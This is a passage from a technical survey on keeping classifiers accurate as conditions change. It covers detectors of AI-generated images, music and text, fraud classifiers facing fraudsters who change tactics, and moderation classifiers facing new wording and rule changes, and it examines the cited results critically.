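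### Averaging old and new parameters

Averaging a detector's parameters from before and after fine-tuning gives a partial update. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$ on the old task and $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-1)^2$ on the new one. The old detector has $\theta = 0$ and the fine-tuned one has $\theta = 1$, and each has a total loss of 0.5 across the two tasks. Their average, $\theta = 0.5$, has a loss of 0.125 on each task, or 0.25 in total. Real detectors have more complicated losses, but Wang, Lan and colleagues found that parameters between the old and new ones often gave better overall accuracy than either.

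LiteUpdate combines three sets of parameters:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = 0.6\,\theta_0 + 0.2\,\theta_1 + 0.2\,\theta_2$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the old detector, $\theta_1$ is a version fine-tuned on selected samples, and $\theta_2$ is a version fine-tuned on random samples. To select samples, the method finds images near the old detector's decision boundary, mostly ones the detector narrowly misclassified. It keeps the real images and gives the prompts of the generated ones to the new generator.

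The sample selection may contribute little. In an ablation with the AIDE detector and Stable Diffusion 3.5 as the new generator, fine-tuning on selected samples gave an average accuracy of 85.8% over the old and new generators, compared with 87.2% for random samples. Merging raised the average to 93.0%. Merging the old detector with only the randomly fine-tuned one would show whether the selected samples add anything, but Lu and colleagues do not report that result.

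Merging also makes the detector learn less about the new generator. When LiteUpdate adapted the NPR detector to DALL-E 3, accuracy on the old generator was 87.7% instead of 71.2%, but accuracy on DALL-E 3 was 75.2% instead of 81.4%. With a third detector, FreqNet, accuracy on DALL-E 3 rose only from 62.4% to 63.1%.

The staged method of Wang, Lan and colleagues starts with a detector trained to generalise. Each update trains it on distorted copies of the new images to avoid overfitting and penalises parameter changes in directions where the old loss curves steeply. It then averages the new parameters with the old ones, giving the new parameters a weight of $1/T$ for $T$ generators. Adding the averaging step to the curvature penalty raised final accuracy from 79.1% to 86.0%, and adding the distorted copies raised it to 91.0%. Adding a store of 500 old images raised it to 92.3%.

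A much simpler method that only mixed in 10% of the previous data reached 90.7%, so most of the benefit did not require the full design. The paper also reports average forgetting of 8.9 points for the full method, but under its own definition, a final average of 92.3% over 14 generators allows at most 8.3 points, so the average accuracy is the safer figure.

### Replaying old examples

Mixing stored examples into an update is called replay. *Fleet* uses it to adapt an image detector with as few as one to ten images from a new generator. The researchers first train the detector on 144,000 images, some real and some from two old generators. The detector divides its features into eight groups, called subspaces, and learns to weight some more heavily for real images and others for generated ones. If a new generator's images activate the subspaces for real images, an extra loss term pushes them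 towards the subspaces for generated images. Each update also replays old images from a set of 1,000.

With one new image per generator, Fleet recognised 76.1% of generated images across the 64 generators, and with ten, 88.2%. After the ten-image update, it also classified 97.1% of real images correctly. Some generators remained difficult. For example, accuracy on Seedream 4.0 rose from 20.4% to only 73.1%.

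The researchers also updated one detector for five generators in sequence. Accuracy on the original validation images fell only from 99.98% to 99.78%. Accuracy on GPT-4o images was 88.1% just after the GPT-4o update and 91.0% after two more updates, so updating for later generators can improve detection of earlier ones. Five updates are too few to show whether these results would hold over a longer sequence.

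Images that circulate online differ from fresh output because people crop, compress and edit them. Pantsios and colleagues therefore built an automatic pipeline to collect real cases from fact-checking articles:

1. A language model reads each article and describes any AI-generated images that it mentions.
2. A vision-language model picks the images on the page that match a description.
3. The pipeline adds visually similar images from the article, and pairs the generated images with similar real photographs.

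The researchers collected 2,884 images from 3,841 articles. In a manual check of 300 images, about 92% had the right label. Fact-checkers only cover images that attracted suspicion, so the collection probably under-represents the most convincing fakes. The researchers added training images from 19 recent generators, with up to about 275 from each.

Training on both sources raised average accuracy over nine test sets from 72.5% to 80.5% for the detector RINE and from 75.5% to 84.6% for another detector, SPAI. When RINE was trained without replaying any old data, its accuracy on Chameleon, an older set of difficult real-world images, fell from 79.6% to 66.2%. Its AUROC on Chameleon also fell, from 0.88 to 0.79, so a new threshold would not have fully reversed the loss. With 5% of the old data replayed, accuracy was 78.6% and AUROC was 0.90.

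Training only on the fact-checked images, with replay, also improved accuracy on the 19 recent generators by 7 points, even though the researchers had not sampled them for training. Some of those generators' output may already have been circulating online.

### Adding a classifier for each generator

IncrementDET leaves the old detector unchanged. It passes each track through a pretrained music encoder whose parameters never change. For each new generator, it trains a small linear classifier to separate that generator's tracks from a fixed set of human-made tracks, a step Du and colleagues call enrolment. The detector flags a track if any classifier scores it above that classifier's threshold.

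Every added classifier is another chance to accuse a human musician. If twelve classifiers each had a false-positive rate of 5% and made independent errors, together they would flag $1 - 0.95^{12} = 46\%$ of human tracks. To keep the overall rate at $\alpha$ with $m$ classifiers, IncrementDET sets each one's rate to

$$\alpha' = 1-(1-\alpha)^{1/m}$$

For twelve classifiers and an overall target of 5%, each classifier can have a false-positive rate of at most 0.43%. Without this correction, the measured overall rate reached 33.6%. This is below the 46% expected from independent errors because the classifiers tend to make mistakes on the same tracks. With the correction, the overall rate stayed between 3.2% and 4.3% on familiar sources of human music, but was between 5.5% and 7.9% on new ones.

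The stricter thresholds cause a mild form of forgetting. After twelve generators had been enrolled, they had reduced detection of Suno, a popular commercial generator, from 99.5% to 82.5%. Suno was also the hardest to learn from few examples. With 25 tracks, its detection rate was only 57.0%, while ten of the twelve generators reached at least 97.5%. All the music was instrumental, so performance on songs with vocals is unknown.

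The table compares the updating methods. The music rows give true-positive rates at a 5% false-positive rate, and the image rows give accuracies.

| Method | Training examples for each new generator | New generators | Old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning, SpecTTTra | 25 tracks | 40.6% → 84.6% | 94.8% → 43.1% |
| LiteUpdate, AIDE on Midjourney | 1,000 images, including real ones | 77.7% → 90.4% | 98.3% → 95.7% |
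| Fleet, 64 generators | 10 images | 88.2% after updating | 99.96% after updating |
| Wang, Lan and colleagues | 100 to 1,000 images | 92.3% average, old and new | Included in the average |
| Pantsios and colleagues, RINE | Up to about 275 images, plus fact-checked cases | 71.7% → 92.1% | 79.6% → 78.6% (Chameleon) |
| IncrementDET | 25 tracks | 68.0% → 93.2% | 99.4% → 99.2% |

The rows use different data and starting detectors, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. But they show that an update can work with tens or hundreds of examples if it also preserves the detector's existing abilities.

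### Meta-learning compared with fine-tuning

*A Comprehensive Survey of Challenges and Opportunities of Few-Shot Learning* (2025) describes meta-learning as including practice at adapting to sampled tasks. None of the methods in the table is meta-learning in this strict sense. Fleet comes closest in purpose, but its initial training includes no such practice.

*Few-Shot Learner Generalizes Across AI-Generated Image Detection* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes a more closely related approach. Its detector learns a measure of similarity in advance, then uses a few images to represent an unseen generator without further training. Such methods count as metric-based meta-learning when they train on simulated few-shot tasks, though they lack MAML's inner gradient update. Wu and colleagues report that ten extra samples raised average accuracy on a standard benchmark by 11.6 percentage points.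 In the *Fleet* tests, however, the same method recognised only 68.3% of generated images with ten examples, and its accuracy on the old validation set was 74.8%.

*Fleet* also provides the most direct comparison with ordinary fine-tuning. The baseline was the same pretrained vision model, fine-tuned with the same replay images but without the subspaces. On eight difficult generators, its mean accuracy was 91.4%, against 93.3% for Fleet. Fleet recognised more generated images (91.0% against 86.1%) but slightly fewer real ones (95.5% against 96.6%). Most of the performance therefore came from a strong pretrained model, replay and ordinary fine-tuning.

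Du and colleagues similarly fine-tuned a single linear classifier on the frozen music features, using 25 new tracks. It detected 86.3% of the new generator's tracks and 96.0% of the others. Enrolment did better on both, at 93.2% and 99.2%, but even without it, freezing the features prevented most of the forgetting seen in SpecTTTra. None of these studies compares a detector trained with MAML to the same detector with ordinary fine-tuning, so they offer no direct evidence that MAML helps.

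### A limit on every text detector

Updating can help only if the new generator's output still differs from human work. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, express this as a bound. Let $TV$ be the total variation distance between human and machine text, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of texts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. For any detector,

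$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + TV - \frac{TV^2}{2}$$

A detector's AUROC can be at most $0.5 + TV - TV^2/2$, where $TV$ is the total variation distance between the distributions of human and machine text. This is because the true-positive rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most $TV$ at any threshold, and AUROC is the average true-positive rate over all false-positive rates. If $TV = 0.5$, the highest possible AUROC is $0.875$. If $TV = 0.2$, it is $0.68$, and a detector that flags 5% of human texts can catch at most 25% of machine texts.

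The same inequality can give a lower limit on the distance between machine and human writing, which the bound alone does not establish. The best bilingual classifier in *LLMTrace* caught 97.9% of machine texts at a false-positive rate of 1%, so $TV$ on that dataset must be about 0.97 or more. A detector may therefore fail on a new generator because of what it has learned, rather than because the generator's text is too similar to human writing. However, people can edit or paraphrase machine text to bring it closer to human writing.

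Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) reply in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that longer texts or several samples from the same source raise the limit. Suppose a phrase appears in 60% of machine texts and 40% of human texts, and the two kinds of text don't otherwise differ. $TV$ is then 0.2, and checking a single text for the phrase gives an AUROC of 0.60. Counting how many of 25 independent texts from the same source contain it raises the AUROC to about 0.93, and using 100 texts raises it to more than 0.99.

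The number of samples needed grows roughly with $1/TV^2$, so halving the distance requires about four times as many. Using more samples works for an account that posts often, but less well for a teacher with one essay, and it assumes that all the samples have the same origin. In mixed texts, where a detector has to locate each machine-written passage, longer texts can be harder in practice. In the *LLMTrace* tests, one detector found 84% of these passages in texts of up to 200 words but only 15% in texts of 2,000 words or more.

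### Watermarks and provenance records

Developers can also add a deliberate signal to generated text, so that detectors need not rely on accidental traces. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that uses a secret key and the preceding text to mark part of the vocabulary as "green" before each token (a word or word fragment). It then makes the language model more likely to choose green tokens. If half the tokens would be green by chance, an unwatermarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones. A count of 130 is 4.2 standard deviations above that average, and a count at least that high would occur by chance in about one in 90,000 unwatermarked texts.

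A watermark test needs the key but no training examples, so it keeps working when a new model replaces the old one, provided the developer uses the same scheme. Paraphrasing can weaken the signal, and people who run an open model themselves can turn the watermark off. Tolstykh and colleagues report that text still usually has no watermark.

A provenance record is signed information about an item's origin and edits, attached to its file. Checking the signature shows who issued the record and whether anyone has altered the signed content, whichever generator produced it. But a screenshot or an upload that strips the metadata can remove the record, so a missing watermark or record does not show that a person made the item. Unmarked content still needs a detector that learns from the traces generators leave.

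## Fraud classifiers facing opponents who change tactics

A fraud classifier scores events such as card payments and account openings, and a bank or shop uses the scores to decide which to block or investigate. Anyone with access to a new image generator can produce labelled examples of its output, but a fraud classifier's operator can't get labelled examples of a new tactic until fraudsters have tried it and somebody has reported it.

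### Rare positives

Suppose a classifier scores 1,000,000 transactions, of which 0.1% are fraudulent, and has a false-positive rate of 0.5%. The 999,000 honest transactions produce 4,995 false alarms, however many frauds the classifier catches. Fraudsters then change tactics, and the detection rate falls from 80% to 50%:

| Detection rate | Frauds caught | Frauds missed | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy |
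|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 800 | 200 | 4,995 | 13.8% | 99.48% |
| 50% | 500 | 500 | 4,995 | 9.1% | 99.45% |

Investigators now see ten false alarms for every real fraud instead of about six. Accuracy hardly changes, and a classifier that never flagged anything would be more accurate, at 99.9%. Researchers therefore often report average precision, which averages precision over different detection rates.

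*Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026) tested a classifier on data from a later period than its training data. AUROC fell from 0.977 on validation data to 0.853 on the later data, and average precision fell from 0.925 to 0.537. Fraud was rarer in the later period, but that alone would have lowered average precision and not AUROC, so the classifier must also have become worse at ranking fraudulent cases above legitimate ones.

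### Late and missing labels

According to *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021), an investigator may take minutes or days to label a transaction, and outside reports of fraud take days or weeks to arrive. *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels* (Sethi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual delay at one to six months.

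Operators can't always find out whether what they blocked was fraud. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) points out that if a bank refuses to open an account, it can't learn whether the applicant would have committed fraud. In the example with 80% detection, the operator might block all 5,795 flagged transactions. If it leaves them out of the next training set, the new classifier learns only from the frauds that the old one missed, and may become worse at detecting the kinds the old one caught. If it labels them all as fraud, 86% of those labels are wrong.

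A control group can supply the missing labels. The operator approves a random share of transactions regardless of their scores and waits to see which turn out to be fraudulent. With a 1% control group, about 58 flagged transactions go through, including 8 frauds. The margin of error on precision is about 9 percentage points, which is too wide to distinguish a precision of 13.8% from one of 9.1%. A 10% control group would reduce the margin to about 3 points, but would let through 80 frauds that the classifier had caught.

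Delay can make even correct labels useless. Suppose that fraudsters switch to a new tactic every 30 days and labels take 60 days:

| Days | Current tactic | Tactic in the newest labelled transactions |
|---|---|---|
| 61–90 | C | A |
| 91–120 | D | B |
| 121–150 | E | C |

The newest labels always describe a tactic from two changes ago. Retraining every night instead of every month wouldn't help, because no label for the current tactic exists yet. In general, if labels take $\tau$ days and a tactic lasts $T$ days, the operator has labels for the current tactic during a share

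$$\max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{\tau}{T}\right)$$

of its life. A delay of 10 days would provide labels for two-thirds of each 30-day period. Most methods for learning from changing data assume that labels arrive immediately, according to *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026), which treats the ratio of delay to drift as an open problem. The old labels can still help if the new tactic resembles an earlier one, or if fraudsters return to a tactic they had dropped.

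Sethi and colleagues try to detect a failing classifier before the labels arrive by training a second model to predict when the first will make a mistake. On two datasets from a payment network, this method detected drops in performance better than statistical drift tests did. An operator can use these warnings to tighten other checks, but they don't provide correct labels for retraining. The second model also learns from past mistakes, so it may miss a tactic that causes a new kind of mistake.

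### The game between a filter and a spammer

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, argue that ordinary methods for handling drift are not enough here, because they don't allow the change in the data to depend on the classifier. They model the problem as a game and test it on spam. The filter is a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from each word:

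$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid x)}{P(\text{genuine}\mid x)} = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{genuine})} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(x_i\mid \text{spam})}{P(x_i\mid \text{genuine})}$$

The spam filter blocks a message $x$ if its total score is above a threshold. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the score below the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than the spammer gains by getting the message through.

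In the experiments, a delivered spam message was worth 20 units to the spammer, and adding a word cost 1 unit. If a message scores 6 points above the threshold and each harmless-looking word lowers the score by 0.5, the spammer needs 12 words and will add them. If each word lowers the score by only 0.25, the spammer needs 24 words and won't add them, because that would take more units than the delivered message is worth.

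The filter can respond by working out which spam messages would turn into each message it receives. It then uses

$$P_A(x'\mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'} P(x\mid \text{spam})$$

where $A(x)$ is the spammer's best version of $x$. A message that just gets under the old threshold becomes suspicious if it is also the cheapest disguise for a common kind of spam.

Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on 481 spam messages and 2,412 genuine ones from a linguistics mailing list. These are the results with the lowest of their three penalties for blocking genuine mail:

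| Spammer's method | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | – |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
| Adding words, with longer words costing more | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Neither filter blocked more than two genuine messages in any of these tests. The adversary-aware filter recovered almost all the loss from added words, but the experiment gave the filter and the spammer each other's costs and payoffs. The spammer also knew every word probability in the filter and assumed that the filter made no adjustment for manipulation. The simulated spammers behaved exactly as the filter predicted, so the experiment doesn't show how well the filter would do against real ones.

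When the researchers repeated the game with added words, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Words that had made a message look genuine became signs of spam once spammers used them. Spammers then dropped those words, and the words became signs of a genuine message again.

Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, call it unrealistic to assume that an attacker has perfect knowledge of a classifier. They study how an attacker can learn enough to evade one, and give efficient methods for reverse-engineering linear classifiers. Keeping a classifier secret is therefore only a partial defence.

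### Why the cost of evasion matters

In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) consider a classifier that everyone can see. A person with features $x$ can change them to $y$ at a cost $c(x,y)$. Acceptance is worth 1 to them and rejection −1, so a rejected person will change if some accepted $y$ costs less than 2. The designer wants to classify people correctly by their original features. This setup is a special case of the performative prediction loop, which can prevent retraining from converging.

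In the simpler version of the model, the designer knows the correct label for every $x$, while in the other the designer has only a sample of labelled examples. Both versions assume that the designer and the person being classified know the costs, and that the person also knows the classifier.

Hardt and colleagues solve the problem efficiently for what they call separable costs:

$$c(x,y) = \max\{0,\; c_2(y)-c_1(x)\}$$

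Here $c_1$ is a function of the starting features and $c_2$ is a function of the final features $y$. For example, each could be the price of obtaining those features. The best classifier then accepts anyone whose $c_2(y)$ reaches a threshold, which the designer raises to allow for gaming.

Suppose that genuine customers have at least 12 months of purchase history and fraudsters have at most 8. Suppose also that each extra month costs a fraudster 1 unit to fake, and that being accepted is worth 2 units. A threshold of 10 months then accepts every genuine customer and keeps out every fraudster, because even a fraudster with 8 months of history would gain nothing by faking 2 more.

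If faking a month of history costs only 0.1, fraudsters can afford almost 20 extra months. The threshold then has to be 28 months to keep them out, and a genuine customer with 12 months of history would have to fake another 16 to pass. Faster retraining can't solve this. New labels might give a better estimate of how much history fraudsters start with, but fraudsters could still reach any threshold below 28 months.

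The bank can instead require something harder to fake, or make a successful fraud less valuable. If it delayed withdrawals so that acceptance was worth only 0.4 units, a threshold of 12 months would work even at the lower price. Making it more expensive for fraudsters to change tactics could also give the bank more time to learn. If they kept each tactic for 90 days instead of 30, labels that take 60 days to arrive would be available for the last 30 days.

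Generative AI could have the opposite effect by making convincing messages and forged documents cheaper to produce. In the spam example, halving the cost of each added word would reduce the cost of the 24-word disguise from 24 to 12, so the spammer would use it. Both papers predate modern language models, so their experiments can't show how large this effect is.

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assigned a penalty to changing each of 15 features. The penalty was low for adding words and high for removing a link, because the link might be the purpose of the message. In simulations of spammers gaming the classifier, their method did better than a standard linear classifier, even when the spammers made only small changes or the assumed penalties were somewhat wrong. However, the penalties were rough guesses, and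 the spammers in the data were not reacting to this classifier.

The assumption of separable costs is also restrictive. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that for any two sets of features, moving in at least one direction must be free. This excludes a fraudster who has to buy a new device to look like customer A and a different one to look like customer B. Hardt and colleagues prove that for general costs, even finding a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) studies the case where the designer doesn't know people's costs and has to learn from how they respond.

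### Scheduled retraining on later data

The best tests of retraining use real fraud from after the training period and only the labels an operator would have had at the time. *SR-Fraud* (2026) follows this approach for its baseline, a classifier it retrains every month, allowing two cycles for labels to mature.

Results from a single month can be misleading. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a shop's existing fraud system on four later months of real payments. With a target detection rate of 80%, precision was 61.27% in April and 19.27% in May. A team that retrained its classifier between a bad month and a good one could easily credit the retraining for an improvement that would have happened anyway. To check, it would have to run the old classifier on the good month too.

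Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, compared a fixed model with retrained versions on a public dataset of card transactions. He trained an Isolation Forest, which flags unusual transactions without using fraud labels, on the earliest 60% of the data and tested it on four later periods of 59,054 transactions each. Its F1 score fell from 0.27 in the first period to 0.20 in the last. The retrained versions scored 6% to 10% higher, but their scores also declined.

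The decline probably wasn't caused by the model's age. Ozechi trained a new model on each of the four periods and tested every model on all of them. Even the model trained on the last period did worse on that period than on the first. A random forest trained on fraud labels from the original training data showed no significant decline. Tests found no change in the relationship between the inputs and fraud, although 54% to 70% of the input features shifted significantly. The data are real and in time order, but they don't appear to contain the change in tactics that retraining is supposed to address.

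*MANTIS* (2025) gives clearer evidence from a related problem, detecting malicious web domains. Its developers trained a classifier on one week of data and tested it on the following weeks, repeating this at the start of three different months. Precision stayed within 3% on average for three weeks, although the decline became noticeable after 14 days. They retrain the classifier daily and recommend retraining at least every two weeks. This schedule may not suit payment fraud, because new labels may take longer than two weeks to arrive.

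### Retraining only when the data drift

Retraining has costs, so an operator may prefer to wait for evidence that it is necessary. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, tested a rule that does this. Each year, it measures how much the inputs have changed and then chooses a response:

1. If the change is small, do nothing.
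2. If it is moderate, recalibrate the scores, but only if calibration error is high.
3. If it is large, retrain the model. Recalibrate it as well if AUROC or calibration has become poor.

Rahman and Tabassum compared four policies over nine years, using data on 1.35 million loans from 2007 to 2018. The task was to predict default, not fraud. They counted each retraining as 5 units of cost and each recalibration as 1. Volatility is the average yearly change in AUROC plus the average yearly change in calibration error.

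| Policy | Average AUROC | Average calibration error | Volatility | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Yearly recalibration | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Yearly retraining | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Drift-triggered updates | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

Recalibration made the probabilities more accurate but didn't improve the ranking. Retraining improved both. The drift-triggered policy achieved about 62% of yearly retraining's gain in AUROC with one retraining and two recalibrations. At the paper's prices, these updates should cost 7 units, but the paper reports 12. That figure may include the initial training, which the costs of the other policies leave out.

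The evidence that drift-triggered updates make performance steadier than yearly retraining does is weak. The difference in volatility is small, and the 95% intervals overlap almost completely. Rahman and Tabassum chose the rule's thresholds using the same nine years on which they evaluated it, which an operator could not have done in advance. They also assumed that each year's defaults are known before the next year begins, although a loan issued in December would have had only a few weeks to default.

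Retraining alerts based on changes in feature distributions can also miss new fraud tactics, because fraud is rare. *ChequeMark* (2026), a system for detecting fraudulent cheque deposits, proposes an alert if a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds a change in an important feature with $p < 0.01$. The test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 0.1% of transactions are fraudulent and every fraudster changes tactics, this gap can grow by at most 0.001. With a million transactions in each sample, the gap must reach about 0.0023 to trigger an alert. The test would therefore miss the new tactic, but a small change in how honest customers shop could easily trigger an alert.

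The *ChequeMark* proposal, which is not yet in use, also includes an alert for when average precision over 30 days falls by more than 5%. This is the right thing to measure, but the alert comes late because it depends on labels. Retraining can also be the wrong response. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that corrupted data can look like real drift, and a model retrained on it would learn from the corruption, so it adds the option of returning to an earlier version. Its tests use data with artificially added drift.

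### Meta-learned fraud detection

Meta-learning should suit fraud detection because a new tactic has few labelled examples at first. Feng, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Credit Fraud Detection with Meta-Learning*, train a classifier with MAML, treating different fraud-detection problems as tasks. They report 95.7% accuracy, 90.3% precision and an 85.5% detection rate, compared with 94.8%, 88.6% and 83.7% for the best of four other neural networks.

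The data contain about 280,000 European card transactions, 492 of them fraudulent. They cover only two days, so they can't show how fraudsters change tactics over weeks or months. Feng and colleagues added artificial fraud patterns to the test data and found only a small decline in performance, but nobody trying to evade the classifier chose those patterns. Feng and colleagues also don't say whether they tested on later transactions than they trained on.

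The reported figures also don't match the dataset's fraud rate of 0.17%. If precision and the detection rate refer to fraud, all three figures can be correct only if about 18% of the test transactions were fraudulent. The false-positive rate would then be about 2%, and precision at a fraud rate of 0.17% would be about 7% instead of 90%.

*A Unified Meta Learning and Domain Adaptation Framework for Credit Fraud Detection* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two days of data and combines meta-learning with a penalty that makes the average internal representations of old and new transactions more similar. The method reached 78.1% accuracy, 78.9% precision and a 76.3% detection rate, slightly better than the five other methods in the comparison. The same calculation suggests that half of the test transactions were fraudulent and that the false-positive rate was about 20%. With that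 false-positive rate, fewer than one in a hundred alerts would be correct at the real fraud rate.

Neither comparison includes the same network with ordinary fine-tuning on the same labels, so the small gains may not come from meta-learning. There is therefore very little evidence that meta-learning helps against real fraudsters who adapt. Fraudsters also have an incentive to choose tactics unlike their earlier ones, and meta-learning is weakest against such tactics.

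Meta-learning is more promising where investigators can confirm a few cases within days, because even a method that needs only ten labels won't help if tactics change before they arrive. A fair test would use earlier months of fraud as the training tasks, adapt the classifier with only the labels available on a given day, and measure how much fraud it catches the following month. It would compare the result with ordinary fine-tuning on the same labels, at the same false-positive rate.

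## Moderation classifiers facing users who change their wording

A moderator can usually judge a post by reading it, whereas a bank may wait months to learn whether a payment was fraudulent. But the correct verdict depends on the platform's written rules, and those can change, just as users' wording can.

In the traditional method described in *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), a platform writes guidelines, annotators label posts according to them, and a model learns from the labels. Developers then use other labelled posts to choose a score threshold, such as the lowest score at which 90% of flagged posts are real violations. The classifier never receives the guidelines and, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, has to infer them from what the labelled examples have in common.

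Meta usually needs several months to get a few thousand reliable labels, including time for corrections, according to *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*. Policy makers first label a few hundred examples and then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week.

Thresholds can also fail when most scores are close to 0 or 1, because there is little between them to separate. This often happens when a language model reasons before its verdict, since the reasoning has already settled the answer. On one Meta task, the model caught only 5% of violations at the threshold for 90% precision. The researchers then had the model give a first verdict, answer specific questions about the evidence and decide again, which raised the share to 59%. The area under the precision–recall curve rose from 0.77 to 0.89, so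 the scores also ranked violations above other content more reliably.

### New wording and new rules

Suppose a film forum bans posts that give away endings, and fans start writing that a character "retires" instead of "dies". The rule still requires removing these posts, but the classifier has no examples of the new wording, so labelling some would help.

The forum then allows spoilers for films more than ten years old. A post about the ending of a 1990s film now has the opposite label, although its wording is the same. Reweighting the old data can't fix this, because the weights depend only on how common each post is now compared with before.

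Reweighting old posts to match what users write now does not correct labels that a new rule has made wrong. If users write the same posts as before, every weight is 1, and retraining gives the same classifier. If posts about old films become five times as common, the old posts about them get a weight of 5, but their labels are still wrong. Somebody has to relabel the old posts or give the model the new rule.

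Changes in language can also reverse the correct label for a text. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "gammon", which used to mean ham and became a political insult.

### How much accuracy new wording costs

*HALTT* (2026) cites earlier studies in which hate speech classifiers did much worse on posts written long before or after their training data. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 language models for a similar decline on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o's F1 score on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60.

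Most of that fall probably reflects a change in class proportions. One small model, FLAN-T5-small, apparently labelled every post harmless, and its F1 score on harmless posts rose from 0.67 to 0.83. For such a model, F1 equals $2q/(1+q)$, where $q$ is the share of harmless posts. The share of hateful posts must therefore have fallen from about 50% to 29%. Combining these shares with the published F1 scores gives approximate error rates:

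| Model | Hateful posts detected, 2017 → 2022 | Harmless posts flagged, 2017 → 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% → 81% | 31% → 36% |
| FLAN-T5-xl | 74% → 66% | 23% → 30% |
| Perspective API | 35% → 34% | 8% → 8% |

GPT-4o detected hateful posts as reliably as before but flagged somewhat more harmless ones. FLAN-T5-xl got worse on both measures. Even if GPT-4o's error rates had stayed at their 2017 levels, its F1 score would have fallen to about 0.63. GPT-4o's training data ran to 2023, so this test doesn't measure how it would handle wording that appeared later.

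In a second test, Di Bonaventura and colleagues replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a recently coined word that has the same meaning. Six of the 20 models classified the two versions differently in more than 10% of cases. GPT-4o did so in 9% and Perspective API, a dedicated toxicity scorer, in 3%. Rankings on four standard hate speech benchmarks did not reliably predict which models would do well on either test.

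### Retraining on recent human decisions

In the most direct update, moderators judge a random sample of recent posts under the current rules. Developers then add old examples whose labels are still correct, retrain the classifier, and choose a new threshold using recent decisions they kept out of training. After a rule change, it also helps to have experts relabel a fixed test set, as *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes. Comparing the old and new labels shows how much the rule change affects the labels before developers change the classifier.

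Retraining may need fewer labels than it used to. In the Meta study, a model was trained with reinforcement learning to read the policy and a post, then write out its reasoning and a verdict. With a few hundred labelled examples, it often matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on tens of thousands. On one task, training on 61 examples where the model's repeated answers disagreed worked about as well as training on all 677 (F1 scores of 0.88 and 0.87).

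In a separate comparison of reward designs, a better reward raised recall from 58% to 71% and precision from 43% to 54%, so almost half of the flagged items were still legitimate. The study did not test the classifiers after a rule change.

In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated a change in moderation rules with 50,000 posts from the social network Xiaohongshu. Moderators had rated each post on a four-level scale for its risk of stirring up hostility between men and women. New exemptions, such as one for factual posts about a single person, changed the labels of 10,000 posts without changing the posts.

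Their system, CaseLaw, stores past decisions in an editable library:

1. A fixed model extracts each post's main claim, topic and riskiest phrases.
2. The system finds the 16 most similar cases in the library.
3. Each case that is similar enough casts a vote for its own label. Developers set the required similarity case by case, balancing missed violations against false alarms.
4. If no case is similar enough, a person reviews the post.

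After a rule change, moderators search for affected cases and correct their labels. The table shows results before and after the change, with precision and recall averaged over the four levels:

| Method | Precision | Recall | Safe posts rated safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | 77% → 65% | 77% → 66% | 85% → 68% |
| Language model given the policy | 50% → 46% | 50% → 46% | 55% → 55% |
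| CaseLaw | 85% → 83% | 84% → 83% | 88% → 88% |

After the change, the fine-tuned classifier gave about a third of safe posts a risk label, roughly twice the earlier share. But it probably never received the new labels. A classifier that ignored the change would still correctly label about 77% of the unaffected posts, which make up 80% of the data. These posts alone would give it an overall accuracy of about 62%, close to the reported results.

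CaseLaw, by contrast, had a library of 40,000 cases, and about 8,000 of them would have needed new labels if the changes were spread evenly. The experiment shows that correcting old decisions works, but not that editing a library is better than retraining on the same corrected labels.

### Meta-learning across languages and kinds of abuse

Awal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, adapted the meta-learning algorithm MAML to hate speech. They first fine-tuned a multilingual model on a data-rich language such as English. They then trained it to adapt to small batches from other languages, testing each adapted version on further posts from the same language and from a different one. The final update for a new language used a limited set of labelled posts, for example about 2,000. If there were none, the model used its own confident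 predictions as pseudo-labels, which risks reinforcing its mistakes.

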